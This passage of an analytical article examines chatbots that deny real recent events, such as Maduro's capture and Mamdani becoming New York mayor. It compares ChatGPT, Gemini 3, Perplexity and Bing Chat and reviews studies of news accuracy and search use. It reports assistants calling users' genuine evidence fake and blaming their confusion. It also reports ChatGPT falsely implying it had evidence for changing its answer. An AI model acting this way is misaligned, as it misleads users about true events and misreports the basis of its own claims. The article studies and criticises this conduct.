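This resembles what Bing Chat did in the *Avatar* argument, except that the suspicion came before the answer. A question about a real but astonishing event can look like a question with a false premise. If a system puts less effort into questions that seem to have a false premise, it will do the least checking on the news that its model is least able to assess from memory.

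### Arguments over the mayor of New York

WIRED asked each assistant only once, so its test didn't show how they would have responded if a user had argued back. Two personal accounts from April 2026 describe such arguments with ChatGPT. Neither account states which model was used or whether search was on.

Abe Gurko, a blogger for the Times of Israel, used ChatGPT to edit an article that mentioned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. ChatGPT said the mayor was Eric Adams. Gurko replied that Mamdani had taken office on 1 January, but ChatGPT repeated its claim and suggested Gurko was confused. According to Gurko, it eventually gave in grudgingly. When Gurko later showed it the finished article about the argument, it again denied that Mamdani was mayor and warned, "You cannot publish this as written."

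Gurko's column is meant to be funny and quotes only a few lines of the conversation. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, by a second blogger at In That Howling Infinite, prints a much longer exchange along with Gurko's column. The exchange began when ChatGPT said, more than three months after Maduro's capture, that he was still in power.

The blogger offered one piece of evidence after another:

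1. A list of news outlets and other organizations that had reported the capture. ChatGPT said that no such record existed and asked for the link or text of an actual article.
2. The text of a BBC article. ChatGPT called it "fabricated or corrupted", partly because the writers' names ran together and the word "ADVERTISEMENT" appeared in the text. Both are common when someone copies a web page.
3. An Associated Press report. ChatGPT said that the more authentic the report looked, "the more revealing the seams become", and asked for a working link.
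4. The president's State of the Union address, first an extract and then the full text. ChatGPT took the number of extraordinary events in it as proof that someone had made it up.

ChatGPT's main argument was that such a huge event would have left evidence everywhere, and that it could see none. Whether this is a good argument depends on whether it had looked. If E is the event and N means that the model has seen no independent coverage, then:

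P(E | N) / P(not E | N) = [P(N | E) / P(N | not E)] × [P(E) / P(not E)]

If an event had happened, a model that searched properly would almost certainly find coverage of it, so finding none is strong evidence that it didn't happen. A model that hasn't searched will have seen no coverage whether or not the event happened, so the absence is not evidence. ChatGPT didn't mention searching in its replies, and it dismissed the only coverage it had seen, which came from the user.

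The blogger then showed ChatGPT headlines about a soldier who had allegedly bet on the raid. ChatGPT offered to look into the capture properly, and the blogger accepted. In its next reply, ChatGPT said that Maduro did appear to be in US custody. But it described its evidence as "the material in this conversation", most of which it had just called fake. So it seems to have changed its answer without learning much new.

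The assistant continued to deny that Mamdani was mayor. When the blogger asked a month later whether it had changed its mind, it said yes. In its next reply it partly retracted this, admitting that it had implied it had evidence for the reversal "when I didn't". Bing Chat also gave up a claim without checking it when it apologized in the fifth turn of the *Avatar* argument.

Neither account is easy to verify. The long transcript has stray words in Gujarati, Armenian and other languages in the middle of English sentences. A forger would have had little reason to add them, but they are only weak evidence that the transcript is real. The blogger had also read Gurko's column and pasted it into the chat, so the two reports about the mayor are not fully independent.

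### How the cases compare with Bing Chat

| Case | Search available | Search used | Evidence the user offered | Tone | What ended the dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing Chat on the year, February 2023 | Yes | Unknown | The date on a phone | Hostile, with demands for an apology | No agreement in the published text |
| Gemini 3 on the year, November 2025 | Only after the user turned it on | Yes, once it was on | Articles, images and search results | Accused the user of trickery | The model's own search |
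| Gemini 3 on current events, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | None | Suspicious in its reasoning, normal in its replies | No open dispute |
| ChatGPT on Maduro, January 2026 | Yes | Apparently not | None | Firm, and blamed confusion | WIRED didn't argue, and others soon got correct answers |
| Perplexity on Maduro, January 2026 | Yes | Unknown | None | Firm, and blamed misinformation | WIRED didn't argue, and the company promised a fix |
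| ChatGPT on the mayor, April 2026 (Gurko) | Unknown | Unknown | The date the mayor took office | Dismissive, by the user's account | A grudging concession, later reversed |
| ChatGPT on Maduro, April 2026 (second blogger) | Unknown | No sign of it | Articles, a speech and headlines | Mostly polite, but called the evidence fake | A partial concession after the user asked it to check |

The later assistants differ from Bing Chat most in tone. Gemini 3 accused Karpathy of trickery, and Gurko reports being told, "Do whatever you want", but none is on record as calling the user bad or demanding an apology. ChatGPT told the second blogger, "This isn't you being careless", while calling everything they had sent fake.

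The later denials were more polite than Bing Chat's but not necessarily less harmful. Bing Chat mostly insisted that it was right because it was Bing. ChatGPT gave the second blogger pages of organized reasons, including some sensible remarks about how misinformation works. A reader who didn't already know the facts would have found ChatGPT's reasons much harder to dismiss. The Tow Center worried that such replies could persuade users that someone had misled them about true events.

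In every open dispute, the assistant made a claim that had once been true or reasonable, and blamed the disagreement on the user or the user's sources. Bing Chat blamed the user's phone, Gemini 3 blamed image generators, and ChatGPT blamed fake articles. The user's objection didn't reliably prompt a search. Karpathy had to turn on Gemini 3's search tool, and the second blogger had to ask ChatGPT directly to check.

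The later cases also make some explanations of Bing Chat's behavior less convincing. Google, OpenAI and Perplexity run different models with different instructions, so a mistake specific to Microsoft's rules can't be the general cause of such denials. A lack of human-feedback training can't be the general cause either, because ChatGPT had received that training. Its absence could still help explain why Bing Chat insulted users, which the later assistants mostly did not do.

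### How often assistants get recent events wrong

The largest study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat. Journalists rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025.

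They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. The most common problems were with sources, such as links that didn't support the text. The questions included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made those problems more frequent.

Outdated information was one of the most common kinds of error. About a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each told a broadcaster that he was the current pope. Copilot contradicted itself by also giving the date he died, much as Bing Chat's fourth reply about *Avatar* had contradicted its own dates.

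Some answers also blamed the user. Two broadcasters asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, after two of them had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Gemini denied both times that this had happened. One reply included science fiction films in a list headed "Possible Reasons for Your Confusion".

The BBC's own results suggest some progress. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. But the assistants also refused fewer questions, 0.5% of the total in the larger study compared with 3% in the BBC's first round.

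*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) looked more closely at whether assistants search when they should. It gave five commercial models 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models were trained, and 200 about well-known facts. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option for "not enough information".

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast ran searches for 90% to 92% of the news questions and 1% of the others. Mistral Small ran searches for 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. For 90 of the other 152, it chose "not enough information" without searching. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Mistral Small's instructions discouraged unnecessary searches and GPT-5 mini didn't receive those instructions.

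The wording of the questions also mattered. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model on the news questions as follows:

(A − U) / N

A is the number of questions for which the model searched and answered correctly, U is the number for which it neither searched nor gave a correct, well-reasoned answer, and N is the total number of questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored between 0.83 and 0.85 when the question contained a year or a word such as "latest", but only 0.57 to 0.58 when it didn't.

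WIRED's question about Maduro contained no such word, and Gurko only mentioned the mayor in a text for editing. If ChatGPT depends on similar cues, both were the kind of message it was most likely to answer from memory.

A model's own estimate of where its knowledge ends is also unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared models' actual knowledge of each quarter with the knowledge they claimed. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but its answers still claimed knowledge for another seven quarters. The most advanced models underestimated their knowledge, which is safer because it should lead to extra searches rather than missed ones.

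*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion, that models are good at judging when they don't need to search. It found that answers were better for prompts where the models chose not to search than for prompts where they did. But the prompts that led to searches may have been harder. Answers could also be good on average even if a few were confident denials like ChatGPT's.

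When current models do search, they usually get recent facts right. In tests by Walters and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 93.5% of direct questions correctly with OpenAI's own search tool, although it opened no page in more than half of its searches. OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 models may do better.

When models in these tests cited a source for an outdated answer, the source contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 citations. A user who followed the link would often have found the correct answer, so checking the sources is still useful. Repeating the whole prompt after each page the model opened corrected 41 of 157 failed answers on one kind of task.

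These results don't measure how often an assistant holds on to an outdated claim after a user corrects it, because the EBU, Walters and colleagues, and Pathirage and Srijomkwan all scored only the first answer. Researchers could easily reuse their questions to test this. A simulated user would correct each outdated answer, and the researchers would count how often the model searched again, gave in without searching, or told the user they were mistaken.
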